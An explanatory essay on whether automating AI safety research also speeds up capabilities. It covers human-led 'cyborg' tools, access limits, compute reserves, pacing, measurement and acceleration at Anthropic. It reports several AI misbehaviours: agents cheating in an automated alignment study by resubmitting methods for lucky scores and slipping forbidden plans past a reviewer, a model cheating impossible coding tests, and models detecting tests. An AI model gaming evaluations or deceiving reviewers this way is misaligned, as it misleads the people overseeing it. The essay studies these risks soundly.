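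A company that wants an autonomous agent has to correct these faults, and the author saw each correction as a step toward dangerous AI. The author thought alignment researchers could use the faults instead. A model that wanders and holds no fixed opinions can be a useful source of unexpected ideas, as long as a person picks out the good ones.

The main example is Loom, a program that displays a model's text as a branching tree. A researcher writes a passage, asks the model for several continuations, deletes the weak ones, and asks for more from a promising one. The author calls this combination of person and model a "cyborg" and insists that only the human should steer.

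This would limit the dual-use risk because the AI wouldn't get better at pursuing goals. But the author saw several ways the plan could go wrong. It might not help much, since most of the evidence for it was anecdotal. It could also turn into capabilities research, because the easiest way to make a system more useful is often to let it pursue a goal by itself. The author compared this to designing a missile. Better aim and a better shape make the missile more accurate, but the wind still pushes it off course. Adding a computer that steers it toward the target corrects for the wind, but also makes the missile a little more like an agent.

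Tools like Loom could make this shift easier. They could record which branches a researcher keeps or deletes, and a developer could then train a model on these choices to do the steering itself. The author expected researchers to be strongly tempted to do this, because it would save effort and let them do far more work.

The author worried most that capabilities researchers would adopt the same tools, and called this the "weakest link" in the plan. Alignment research seemed wordier and more philosophical than capabilities research, which relied more on experiments with quick results, so a tool might be able to favor alignment. But if capabilities researchers were progressing mainly by trial and error, they might benefit greatly from help with their thinking.

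*(draft) Cyborg software should be open (?)* relies more heavily on the difference between alignment and capabilities research. Its author built a tool for reading, taking notes and writing prompts with a language model, and argues that it should help alignment more. Alignment researchers, in the author's view, mostly read, write, think and persuade people, whereas capabilities researchers mostly write code and run experiments, and already have great coding tools. The author makes an exception for mechanistic interpretability, which looks more like ordinary AI research.

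Much of today's alignment work resembles that exception, including the experiments run by Chen and colleagues' agents and by Claude for Leike's team. A reading and writing tool could help such a team survey the literature and write up results, but a capabilities team has to do those things too. The author's claim is more plausible for theory or policy work, and it doesn't apply to tools that run experiments.

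After some criticism, the draft's author became less sure. They still wanted to find out how much such tools help each field, but decided that releasing the code would be justified only if the tool favored alignment overwhelmingly.

A newer version of the human-led approach appears in the LessWrong comments on Greenblatt and Stastny's post. One researcher said they had been creating alignment tests much faster since Claude Opus 4.5, and faster still with Opus 4.6. They still came up with most of the ideas themselves and occasionally used one of Claude's. They hoped people could do most of the high-level planning and eventually leave mainly the implementation to AI.

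This keeps people in charge of the direction but abandons the other half of *Cyborgism*, avoiding building agents, so the problem of shared skills returns. However, companies have already built such agents, so a safety team that refuses to use them no longer does much to prevent their development.

Keeping humans in charge also limits the speed of the work. Greenblatt and Stastny expect that in some fields, people would need many months or even years to check a project that would have taken them several years. If people have to approve every important step, a safety team can't move much faster than its reviewers can read and think, and it could fall behind a capabilities team that needs less approval. Greenblatt and Stastny therefore treat human control as temporary. If AI were ready for everything except strategy, for example, people could keep making strategic decisions until later systems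 were good enough.

### Restricting access

A developer who can't make a tool useful only for safety can try to control who uses it. *Cyborgism* suggests starting with mild barriers, such as giving no public demonstrations and avoiding tools that work without practice. If these fail, it says developers should keep much of their work private, restrict access and be prepared to shut the project down. It predicts that the barriers will work worst for the most successful tools, since other researchers would most want those.

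The author of *(draft) Cyborg software should be open (?)* initially took the opposite view. Most people judge an AI model by what they can do with it through an ordinary chat window. If a better interface would let them do much more, the public debate falls behind what the model can already do. The author expresses this as a formula:

discourse lag = model capability × (amplification with the best interface − amplification with the current one)

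Suppose a model has a capability of 10, the best possible interface would multiply this by 3, and the current one multiplies it by 1.5. The lag is the difference between what the model could do with the best interface and what it can do with the current one, or 10 × (3 − 1.5) = 15. If someone releases an interface that multiplies capability by 2.5, the lag falls to 5. Nobody has measured these quantities, so the formula only illustrates the argument. Keeping tools secret leaves voters and lawmakers with an outdated idea of AI, which makes it harder to persuade them to act.

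Tamsin Leake objected in the comments that people who discover how powerful AI is may decide to build more of it. A single group that was capable enough could then cause a catastrophe that everyone else would struggle to stop. Leake agreed that the public would eventually find out, but thought a delay would give people more time to prevent a disaster. The author conceded that good tools let people experiment and make discoveries that unpredictably speed up AI, and gave the example of chain-of-thought prompting, which Conjecture had also cited.

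Sharing a tool with a single company raises a different problem. In the comments on Demski's post, one person encouraged people building tools for alignment research to contact Leike's team at Anthropic. Another replied that they were working on such a tool but weren't sure they should describe it to a frontier lab (a company building the most advanced AI), because they didn't know how to be sure it would speed up only alignment. They wondered whether to use it to make some progress on alignment themselves before telling anyone.

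A frontier lab can use a safety tool on the strongest models, with far more computing power than an independent researcher has. But the lab's capabilities team could use it too. Demski argued that if a lab is certain to build superintelligence before anyone more careful can, people should give it whatever safety technology they have, even if this also speeds up capabilities. He admitted that sharing would do harm if this assumption were wrong. A developer who isn't sure could share test results or a finished safety fix and keep the tool private, though the lab would then get less help.

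OpenAI has set a precedent for releasing a model while restricting its most dangerous uses. In September 2026 it announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities in its safety framework. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. The developer of an automated researcher could similarly give the full version only to approved safety teams.

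Such a restriction would be harder to enforce for research than for hacking. A filter can often recognize a request to break into a server, but the code for training a model to deceive less looks much like the code for training it to program better. The developer would therefore have to judge people and projects instead of individual requests. Small outside groups might then lose access, even though they could independently check the developer's safety claims.

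Such a restriction, like a refusal to publish, applies only to outsiders. To address the dual-use risk fully, access rules would also have to cover the company's own capabilities team.

### Reserving computing power for safety

A company can restrict its own use of a tool by deciding in advance how much of its computing power will go to safety. Automated researchers need chips both for their own reasoning and for running experiments. If the company reserves some of these chips for safety, the capabilities team can't take them whenever it has an urgent project.

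The best-known example is OpenAI's 2023 promise to give the Superalignment team 20% of its computing power over four years. In May 2024, Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* cited unnamed sources who said that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that its allocation never came close to 20%. Leike, who resigned that month, wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". His statement supports the general account but does not confirm how much the team received.

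Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the compute it set aside might have been a small share of its total by the end of the four years. The 20% applied only to compute the company had secured by July 2023. If its total had grown tenfold by then, 20% of the original amount would have been 2% of the new total.

Nobody knows what share would be enough. Greenblatt and Stastny compare the effort needed to keep increasingly capable AI trustworthy and good at safety work with the effort needed to make it that capable. They think the first effort could be negligible if researchers find good general methods early, but it could also be larger than the second, perhaps ten times as large. The table below converts these ratios into shares of a company's total research effort.

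| Safety effort compared with capabilities effort | Share of the total that safety needs |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 9% |
| One quarter | 20% |
| Equal | 50% |
| Ten times as much | 91% |

A 20% reserve is therefore enough only if safety needs at most a quarter of the effort that goes into capabilities. Greenblatt and Stastny expect the burden to become small eventually. They also think this kind of safety work benefits more from additional thinking, and less from additional computing power, than capabilities research does. If so, a company's reserve should cover the AI researchers themselves as well as their experiments.

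A company may have little desire to use AI labor this way. One critic of OpenAI's 2022 plan expected companies to use their AI research assistants mainly for capabilities. Greenblatt and Stastny point out that the market doesn't reward a reliable solution to scheming, because a scheming model that hasn't yet acted on its aims looks as good to customers as an honest one. AI systems may also become so specialized in capabilities research that they aren't much use for safety until they are extremely capable. And if an AI advises its company to slow down, the leaders may ignore the advice because they think the AI is biased toward safety or because they are willing to take more risk.

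Deciding what counts as safety work is also hard. Greenblatt and Stastny note that the boundaries between alignment, capabilities and getting a model to use the abilities it already has are often unclear. Training a model not to cheat on coding tasks, for example, makes it both safer and a better product. A company could therefore fill a 20% reserve with work it would have paid for anyway. A pledge would be more meaningful if it defined which work counts, applied to current computing power instead of a past total, and let outsiders check the accounts.

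### Pairing the tools with limits on pace

The remaining condition is to slow AI development while researchers use the tools. Carlsmith calls people's ability to hold back AI development when safety requires it "capability restraint". In *AI for AI safety*, he hopes for a period in which AI is capable enough to help greatly with safety but not yet capable of overpowering people. Restraint could lengthen this period.

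Slowing capabilities research addresses the objection that the tools leave less time before dangerous AI arrives. In the earlier example of 10% spillover, a tool brought dangerous AI about three months closer but also greatly increased the amount of safety work. If developers later paused capabilities research for three months, they would regain the lost time and keep the additional safety work. Work that takes a certain number of years, such as developing theories or negotiating treaties, would then have as much time as it would have had without the tool.

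But the pause would have to include everyone who benefited from the spillover. If a rival learned the same techniques and continued, the tool would still have helped the rival build dangerous AI sooner. The company that paused would also lose some of its lead, and therefore some of the time it could safely spend on alignment.

The best moment to slow down depends partly on how long a delay people can achieve. With only a short delay, Greenblatt and Stastny would spend a larger share of it at the highest level of capability that developers can make reasonably safe. With about ten years, they would slow down somewhat throughout, spend some of the time just before the handover, and leave some for the AI systems to use afterward. With several decades, they would slow all capabilities progress or perhaps pause much sooner, and also pursue approaches that don't rely on AI, such as emulating human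 brains on computers. They expect delay will be easier to achieve once AI is more capable, but admit that the opposite could happen.

More time would also make it easier to test whether AI is ready to take over safety work. Greenblatt and Stastny expect this testing to be "a huge mess" if people have only a few months to do it, and much easier if they have a few years. One reader asked why researchers couldn't do much of the work in advance, for instance by creating high-quality evaluation data now. This data adds little to AI capabilities if it is used only for testing, but a company could also train on it.

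Companies may still fail to stop at the right point. Greenblatt and Stastny worry that companies will use safety as an excuse to keep building more capable models while putting off preparations for a handover. Handing decisions to AI sounds more frightening than training a better model, even though the better model may be more dangerous. Some leaders may also care a lot about winning. Greenblatt and Stastny imagine one who would rather have a 90% chance of building superintelligence, with a 30% chance of an AI takeover, than a 20% chance of building it with no risk.

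Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. The news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) that Anthropic had committed to the evaluators on its own and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to do the same. Evaluators could check whether a company was keeping to a limit on automated research, but having them there doesn't set one. The steps that would slow development need agreement from competitors and governments.

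A narrower limit might be easier to agree on. Developers could hold back only the most dangerous capabilities and let AI improve at everything else, including safety research. Greenblatt and Stastny want the systems that take over safety work to be as weak as possible at complex reasoning that people can't read, because this ability helps a misaligned AI avoid detection. Unreadable reasoning is a good candidate for a limit if safety researchers can use models that write out their reasoning instead. The ability to learn efficiently from limited data would be much harder to restrict, because it could make AI superhuman in many fields but might also be necessary for safety research.

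## Does automation speed up capabilities more than alignment?

A safety tool improves the balance between safety and capabilities only if it speeds up safety research by a larger factor than capabilities research. AI agents progress fastest on work that a person or a program can check quickly and easily. Critics of automated safety research think capabilities research involves much more of this work than safety research does.

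### Clear scores for capabilities, few for alignment

*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) argues that automation favors capabilities because benchmarks for coding, mathematics and reasoning give an automated researcher a score to improve, and developers can train models directly on problems whose answers a program can verify. For example, when SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, came out in 2024, the best published model solved about 20% of them. By early 2026, several models solved more than 85%.

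Alignment researchers want models that don't deceive people, don't seek power and accept correction. Lermen argues that these properties are hard to define and score. Alignment also raises questions that capabilities research doesn't, such as what a system should do when the people it answers to give it conflicting instructions. He therefore expects automation to speed up capabilities much more than alignment, including dangerous capabilities such as the ability to carry out cyberattacks.

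Part of this claim looks too strong. Chen and colleagues found public benchmarks for ten failures, including deception and power seeking, and their agents improved the scores on both. But a better score may not mean a better-behaved model, because a model that recognizes a deception test can behave well in it and deceive people later. Recognizing a mathematics test, by contrast, doesn't help a model solve the problems.

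Lermen collects evidence that models recognize when they are being tested. In Anthropic's 2026 evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, the model mentioned being tested in about 1% of transcripts, but probes of its internal activity found signs of this awareness in 29%. When researchers suppressed the internal signal, misaligned behavior increased modestly. This fits Leike's view that recognizing tests explained only a small part of earlier models' improvement. But Lermen also cites a study of open models in which this awareness grew predictably with model size, so alignment scores may become less informative as models improve.

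Models can cheat on capability tests too. Bowkis and colleagues report that when researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks, it tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. But people who use the code will find that it doesn't work.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* made a more general version of this point. Developers can eventually judge capabilities by objective measures such as AI revenue or, later, the world's production of chips and electricity. Judging alignment depends on human judgment, which may be wrong. Capabilities researchers can also recover from a failure and try again. The commenter concluded that capabilities research might be easier to automate, however hard people work on automating alignment. If so, only laws or social pressure could slow the people least worried about the danger. Carlsmith replied that he thought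 this very possible.

Another commenter gave an example of how little expertise such a check requires. Someone gives an AI $100,000 and promises to reward it if it turns the money into $1 billion. Before giving the reward, the person waits a year while lawyers and accountants look for fraud, but never has to understand how the AI made the money. The same arrangement can't teach an AI not to take over, because after a takeover nobody could withhold the reward.

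*AI Safety Isn't So Unique* gives another reason alignment might be harder to automate. It may depend more on conceptual breakthroughs, which are probably harder to get from an AI than the routine science behind better capabilities. The post still argues that safety research isn't drastically different from other fields.

### What a difference in speed would cost

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who co-wrote Forethought's appendices on AI tools, has pointed out that how far a company falls behind by staying safe depends on how quickly capabilities research is automated relative to safety research. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company spends 12 months making a more capable model, then three months making it safe. A rival that skips the safety work can use those three months to get a quarter of the way to its next model. AI then makes capabilities research four times as fast, so each new model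 takes three months.

| Speed-up of safety research | Time needed to make the model safe | Rival's progress toward its next model in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 2 months | 67% |
| 4 times | About 3 weeks | 25% |
| 8 times | About 11 days | 12.5% |

In the top row, the careful company waits a month less than before automation but falls much further behind. So even when automation speeds up safety research, companies can have a stronger reason to skip it.

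### How a safety assessment can be wrong without sabotage

Automated safety research could also go quickly and reach the wrong conclusion. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, explains how this could happen even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone. The paper describes a hypothetical series of AI agents, each of which helps people align its successor. People and agents together produce an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the successor is secretly pursuing its own goals, and this estimate could be wrong.

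1. Researchers measure substitutes for what they care about. They can't safely put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does. Instead, they test its honesty, examine its internal activity and experiment on weaker models.
2. Someone judges what the results mean for the real model. This is a hard-to-check task. It has no clear criteria, and people's judgment about it is systematically flawed.
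3. Agents learn to satisfy that judgment. If people reward research that looks right to them, the errors that remain tend to be ones people don't notice.
4. Reviewers approve the work. They may have too much of it to read carefully, and some arguments may be beyond them.
5. Someone combines the results into one estimate but overlooks assumptions that they share.
6. The estimate shows low risk, so the company deploys the model, which then helps assess the next one. If the estimate was wrong, people may find out only when the model does serious harm.

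Bowkis and colleagues expect AI mistakes to be harder to spot than those of human researchers, partly because they may look so different. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model being tested what the researchers are looking for. A human researcher probably wouldn't do this, so a reviewer might not think to check for it.

Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents, each producing 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, would produce about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand reviewers reading full-time could read roughly 100 million words a day, or about one ten-thousandth as much. Capabilities researchers would face the same volume of text, but they could find out whether the resulting model scores better without reading it all.

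The fifth step can go wrong even if each study, taken alone, is correct. Suppose a scheming model has a 10% chance of passing any one of ten tests. If the tests are independent, it has a one in ten billion chance of passing all ten. But if every test relies on the same assumption, and the 10% is the chance that this assumption is wrong, a model that passes one test will pass them all. Its chance of passing all ten is then still 10%, and the ten tests provide no more evidence than one. Bowkis and colleagues expect such hidden connections to be more common in automated research, because agents often share training data and weights.

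Science has usually corrected such mistakes by testing ideas further. Physicists widely believed that a substance called the luminiferous aether carried light waves, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Researchers can't rely on this process for alignment, because the decisive evidence might be a catastrophe.

Bowkis and colleagues consider two ways to train agents for tasks that people can't check. The first is to train them on easier tasks and hope the skill carries over. An agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests before designing a new one. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the agent learns the wrong thing, and nobody can check the new test directly. The second is to break a hard judgment into smaller ones that people can check, as in a debate between two AIs. Some of the smaller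 questions will still be matters of judgment, and current methods don't reliably account for connections between the answers.

The paper makes a strong case that this failure is possible, but it doesn't estimate how likely it is. It cites plenty of errors by current models, though it notes that many are still fairly easy to catch. It gives no data on how often reviewers miss serious errors in automated alignment research compared with human research. A company might avoid some of the added risk by using agents from different developers to reduce shared errors, though the human reviewers would still have biases in common.

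### Starting with the work that people can check

Carlsmith accepts much of this worry but thinks it applies to only part of alignment research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, he divides research by how people can judge the results.

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Capabilities example | Alignment example |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | Check whether a clear score improved | Predicting internet text more accurately | Reducing how often a model is sycophantic |
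| Normal science | Run experiments, test predictions and check the mathematics | Working out why a training method helped | Testing whether training a model to write insecure code makes it misbehave in other ways |
| Conceptual research | Think and argue about it | Making an overall plan for building AGI | Identifying new ways that AI could become dangerous |

The categories depend on how people can check a result, not on how much thought it took to produce. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual advance, but it doesn't count as conceptual research here because scientists could test it. People have been much less successful at settling questions in philosophy or forecasting the distant future, where they can't test their answers in time.

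Carlsmith thinks much of alignment research is normal science, and in some ways unusually easy to do. Researchers can observe and alter an AI model far more freely than a biologist can alter a brain. Their experiments run at the speed of computers and often need less computing power than capabilities experiments. The advantage in computing power may shrink. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures may appear only when an agent works for days, so studying them would take many long runs.

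Carlsmith would use automated researchers for this checkable work first, including research on how to judge the rest. They could test ways for AI to help people evaluate research, or study when a model's good behavior carries over to new situations. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build an alignment MVP without major conceptual advances, much as they might build an AI that does physics without first doing much physics themselves. He still expects safe superintelligence to require conceptual research.

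He gives the example of an AI that learns physics from problems at the easiest of three levels. People who can check answers up to the second level could see whether the skill carries over to that level, which would give them some evidence about the third. One commenter objected that the AI might instead learn to produce answers that look good to people. It would then do well on the two levels that people can check and fail on the third. This resembles Bowkis and colleagues' concern about training on easier tasks.

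Another commenter argued that even normal science depends on ideas that experiments alone don't provide. They had found two very different figures for how quickly nerve cells reabsorb certain chemicals, about one millisecond and about ten. Repeating the experiments would only confirm both figures. The commenter thought one study relied on the false assumption that it was measuring reabsorption, and suspected that some alignment experiments contain similar mistakes.

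Carlsmith replied that if an AI suggested this explanation, people could probably test it. The commenter answered that people can check a flaw the AI points out, but not its assurance that nothing is missing. This objection is hard to answer because a safety assessment needs that assurance. But the same weakness would make AI worse at other sciences, including capabilities research, so companies have commercial reasons to work on it. Carlsmith takes some comfort from this, but he warns that the solution may come too late and that capabilities researchers can usually just try again after a mistake.

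To illustrate how much his plan might help, suppose 80% of capabilities research has clear scores but only 50% of safety research does. At first, AI makes only the work with clear scores faster, by a factor of ten. If the plan succeeds, AI later makes the remaining work three times as fast.

| Field | Overall speed-up at first | Overall speed-up if AI also helps with the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 3.6 times | 6.8 times |
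| Safety research | 1.8 times | 4.6 times |

The speed-up for safety research starts at about half that for capabilities research and rises to about two-thirds, so safety still lags behind. It would overtake capabilities only if the later improvement mainly helped safety. For example, if companies used the new methods only for safety, the final speed-ups would be 4.6 for safety and 3.6 for capabilities.

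### Two experiments with clear scores

Anthropic's main experiments with automated alignment researchers gave the agents a number to improve. In the earlier one, by Wen and colleagues, where a weak model taught a stronger one, the score was the "performance gap recovered", a measure that Burns and co-authors used in 2023:

gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's best score − teacher's score)

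The student is the strong model after it has learned from the weak teacher. The best score is what the same model achieves after learning from correct answers. If the teacher scores 60, the student 75 and the best score is 80, the student has recovered 15 points of the 20-point gap, or 75%.

Researchers can calculate this score only because they have the correct answers. Once AI is better than people at a task, people may no longer have them. Agents can therefore search quickly for good training methods, but people still have to judge whether a method will work on tasks where they can't check the answers. Bowkis and colleagues expect that agents will eventually design such scores themselves. A flaw in one would then affect every study that used it.

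Chen and colleagues studied more familiar problems. Their paper's title limits its claim to "well-characterized" failures, but the title of Anthropic's announcement omits that limit. The limit matters because each failure already had several benchmarks and a body of published research.

The researchers tested the agents' methods in three further ways. For all ten failures, the method with the highest score also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The researchers also tried one leading method for each failure on larger models, 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the original, and the improvement carried over. Finally, they used Petri to simulate conversations of up to five turns, and the trained models behaved better in almost every case. The Petri results are especially useful because the researchers didn't use them to select the methods.

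The original models had roughly 2 to 7 billion weights. In a separate test, teams of 12 agents spent a week on each of two larger models, with 32 and 72 billion weights, and reduced all ten failures at the same time. These results make it unlikely that the agents had merely learned to exploit one test.

The agents nevertheless depended on good tests. When Chen and colleagues had them improve scores on a single benchmark, the result didn't generalize. There might at first be only one benchmark for a new kind of failure, or none.

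The agents also depended on earlier human research. Of their methods for reducing sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on a 2023 study. Without the literature survey, the agents closed 21% of the gap on sycophancy instead of 29%. That comparison rests on one run with the survey and one without, so it is only suggestive. If it holds up, automation may help less with failures that few people have studied.

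### An unequal comparison with human researchers

The 28 human researchers in the study had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. For each of the seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours.

But the humans had to submit their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods and could learn from each one. The scoring rule also puts untested ideas at a disadvantage, since a single failed test can mean a score of zero. Only four of the seven failures had a human idea that scored above zero, and on those the agents took longer to beat the best human idea, an average of 8.6 hours.

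Picking the highest-scoring of 150 methods also exaggerates how good that method is. If all 150 were equally good and their scores varied at random, the highest score would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations above the true value. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They suggest a division of labor in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

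Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 that didn't, and found that the human ideas didn't help the agents. This result is better evidence about who should choose the direction of research. The agents in both groups read the same survey of earlier work, so they still relied on human ideas, but they didn't seem to need a researcher to pick one for them on these problems.

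### A slightly weaker model aligning a stronger one

Carlsmith and Leike hope that each generation of AI can help align the next. The test in which Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 comes closer to this than the work on small models does. But the gap in ability between the two models was small. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and the early Opus 4.8 scored 158.

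Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data and nearly matched the released model's audit score. To guard against two obvious ways of getting a misleading score, Chen and colleagues rejected any set that reduced one failure by making another much worse, or that made the model more likely to notice it was in a test.

The result is promising but limited. The early model had already received some training with alignment-relevant data, so Sonnet 5 didn't start from scratch. The final score also came from the same audit Sonnet 5 had been optimizing for, whereas the main experiment used hidden benchmarks as a separate check. Chen and colleagues call this an early study and plan a broader evaluation.

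### Agents that cheated

After the runs, a monitoring model looked for cheating in the records of 1,601 proposed methods, including the agents' written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed the suspicious cases and confirmed 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten cases involved training data that imitated the benchmarks, and eight involved attempts to get a forbidden plan past the reviewer. Some cases fit more than one category.

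The cheating had little effect on the results. Only one of the 39 cases reached the top three for its failure, and that was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked. None was among the methods that Chen and colleagues reported.

The true rate could be higher than 2.4%, since the monitors count only what they detect. The same model powered the agents and the final reviewer, so the two might share blind spots. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. An agent that optimized harder for its score might tamper with the evaluation. A fake alignment fix could also go unnoticed for much longer than a fake capabilities improvement, which someone would probably notice when the new model performed badly.

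### From alignment results to relative speed

These experiments support automating work on alignment problems that people can score. The concern about shared skills is strongest for these problems, because a developer can most easily switch the same tool from them to capabilities research. The experiments provide little evidence about research that people can't score, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge may not benefit from automation in the same way.

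They also warn that alignment could fall behind if agents have to study failures that take days to appear, because capabilities research gets feedback more easily.

To compare the fields directly, researchers would need to give the same agents both kinds of problem, with the same budget, and find out how long people take to make equal progress on each:

relative speed-up = (human time / AI time on safety) / (human time / AI time on capabilities)

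Suppose a safety problem and a capabilities problem each take people 40 hours, while AI agents need eight hours for the safety problem and four for the capabilities problem. AI makes the safety work five times as fast and the capabilities work ten times as fast, so the relative speed-up is 5 divided by 10, or 0.5. A figure above 1 would mean that automation favors safety.

The August study doesn't provide even the numerator of this fraction. Its human researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas, so nobody knows how long they would have taken to match the agents. Its safety scores also can't be compared directly with SWE-bench results, because closing half the gap on deception may be much harder or easier than closing half the gap on coding.

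### Measurements that would settle the question

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 measurements to track the automation of AI research and its effects. They suspect that safety may be harder to speed up because it is harder to measure, but treat this as an open question. Three of the measurements could compare safety with capabilities directly.

| Measurement | How it would compare the fields | Main weaknesses |
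|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks of AI research tasks | Track how quickly models improve at safety tasks and at capabilities tasks | Most existing benchmarks test software engineering, and problems may leak into training data |
| Experiments with people, AI agents and mixed teams | Measure how much AI improves performance on each kind of task | They are expensive, and results depend on the tasks and on the participants' skill |
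| Staff surveys | Ask safety teams and capabilities teams how much time AI saves them | People may misjudge their own productivity |

Surveys would be the easiest to start. Leike has already informally polled Anthropic's alignment managers, and the company could get a rough comparison by asking managers of capabilities teams how many staff they would give up to keep their AI tools. Chan and colleagues suggest more detailed questions, such as how many hours AI saves each week on writing code, designing experiments or reviewing AI-generated work. The answers could show whether safety teams save time only on coding or also on the judgments that Bowkis and colleagues worry about.

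Experiments would give firmer evidence than people's own estimates of how much a tool helps them, which can be wrong. Researchers could randomly assign people to work with or without AI on both safety and capabilities projects. Some of these projects would need to be long and have unclear goals, because short tasks with clear answers tend to favor agents working alone. A study limited to short, clear tasks could make the two fields look more alike than they are.

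Saving time doesn't produce progress if the work is wrong, so Chan and colleagues also suggest recording how often AI-generated work contains defects and how long people take to find them. This is fairly simple for code. For a research paper, experts may disagree about what counts as a defect, or discover it years later, so the measurement is weakest for the kind of alignment research that people disagree about most.

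Bowkis and colleagues suggest tests that partly avoid this problem. Researchers could take a finished project that an AI hasn't seen, give the AI the early notes and code, and compare its next steps with what the human team did and learned. They could also ask non-experts to judge AI work that experts can check, as a stand-in for experts judging work beyond their ability. In both cases, someone knows the right answer and can count the errors that reviewers miss. If reviewers missed many more errors in AI research than in human research of similar difficulty, the time saved would greatly overstate the real speed-up in safety research.

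Companies would have to provide much of this information, and they may prefer to publish only flattering results. Chan and colleagues suggest sharing the more sensitive measurements with outside auditors or selected government officials. They also recommend that independent groups design the surveys, so that all companies ask the same questions. Otherwise, a company could report a large speed-up for its safety team and leave out an even larger one for capabilities.

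## How much would a safety tool add to progress already under way?

A tool that helps capabilities research more than safety research may still do little harm if it helps capabilities only slightly. The harm depends on the tool's counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happens with the tool and what would have happened without it. AI companies already use AI in their research, so a new tool brings dangerous AI closer only if it lets them do something they couldn't otherwise do, or couldn't do as soon.

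### How far Anthropic has automated its research

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. They were confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to Anthropic's use of AI.

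The main published evidence is a set of benchmark scores. According to passages quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The data include unreleased Anthropic models.

Other ways of reading the scores give smaller numbers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. The philosopher Toby Ord also gets about 1.4 by treating part of the rise as a one-time jump from an unusually large training run. According to Luisa Rodriguez, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores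 weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic didn't redact. Outsiders can't check that reply because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Other figures for the same company look very different, mostly because they measure different things.

- In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February. This is a share of the work, which people still supervised, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it.
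- In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company said that its engineers were each producing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. It added that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) argued that even so, researchers' total output must have more than doubled, though some of his METR colleagues disagreed.
- In October, employees using the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence.

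None of these is a measure of how fast the models improve. A company whose researchers work twice as fast doesn't make progress twice as fast if they then have to wait for experiments. A formula by Greenblatt, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses to analyze METR's result, makes the relationship explicit:

speed of software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

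If research labor doubles and compute stays the same, progress becomes about 1.46 times as fast. Doubling the pace without more compute would take about 3.5 times as much labor. If the employees' figure of 12 were right for the whole company, progress would be nearly four times as fast, well above METR's range.

The formula is also relevant to METR's 80%. Tadepalli, an economist, points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments, as distinct from compute for training the final models. If labor and research compute both double, progress becomes twice as fast, but doubling labor alone would make it only 46% faster. Tadepalli concludes that AI's own share of the acceleration is below 50%.

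Greenblatt had expected a much smaller speed-up. In April 2026, he wrote in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that it was very unlikely that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having its technical staff work four times as fast. According to Rodriguez, Greenblatt now says he was seriously wrong about how much AI would speed up research this year.

METR studied only one company and used tasks that are easy to score. It was told that AI mostly assists Anthropic's researchers and doesn't yet do much on its own. But even the lower estimates imply that a new safety tool would be introduced at a company where AI already does a great deal of the research.

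### What a small increase in speed does to the calendar

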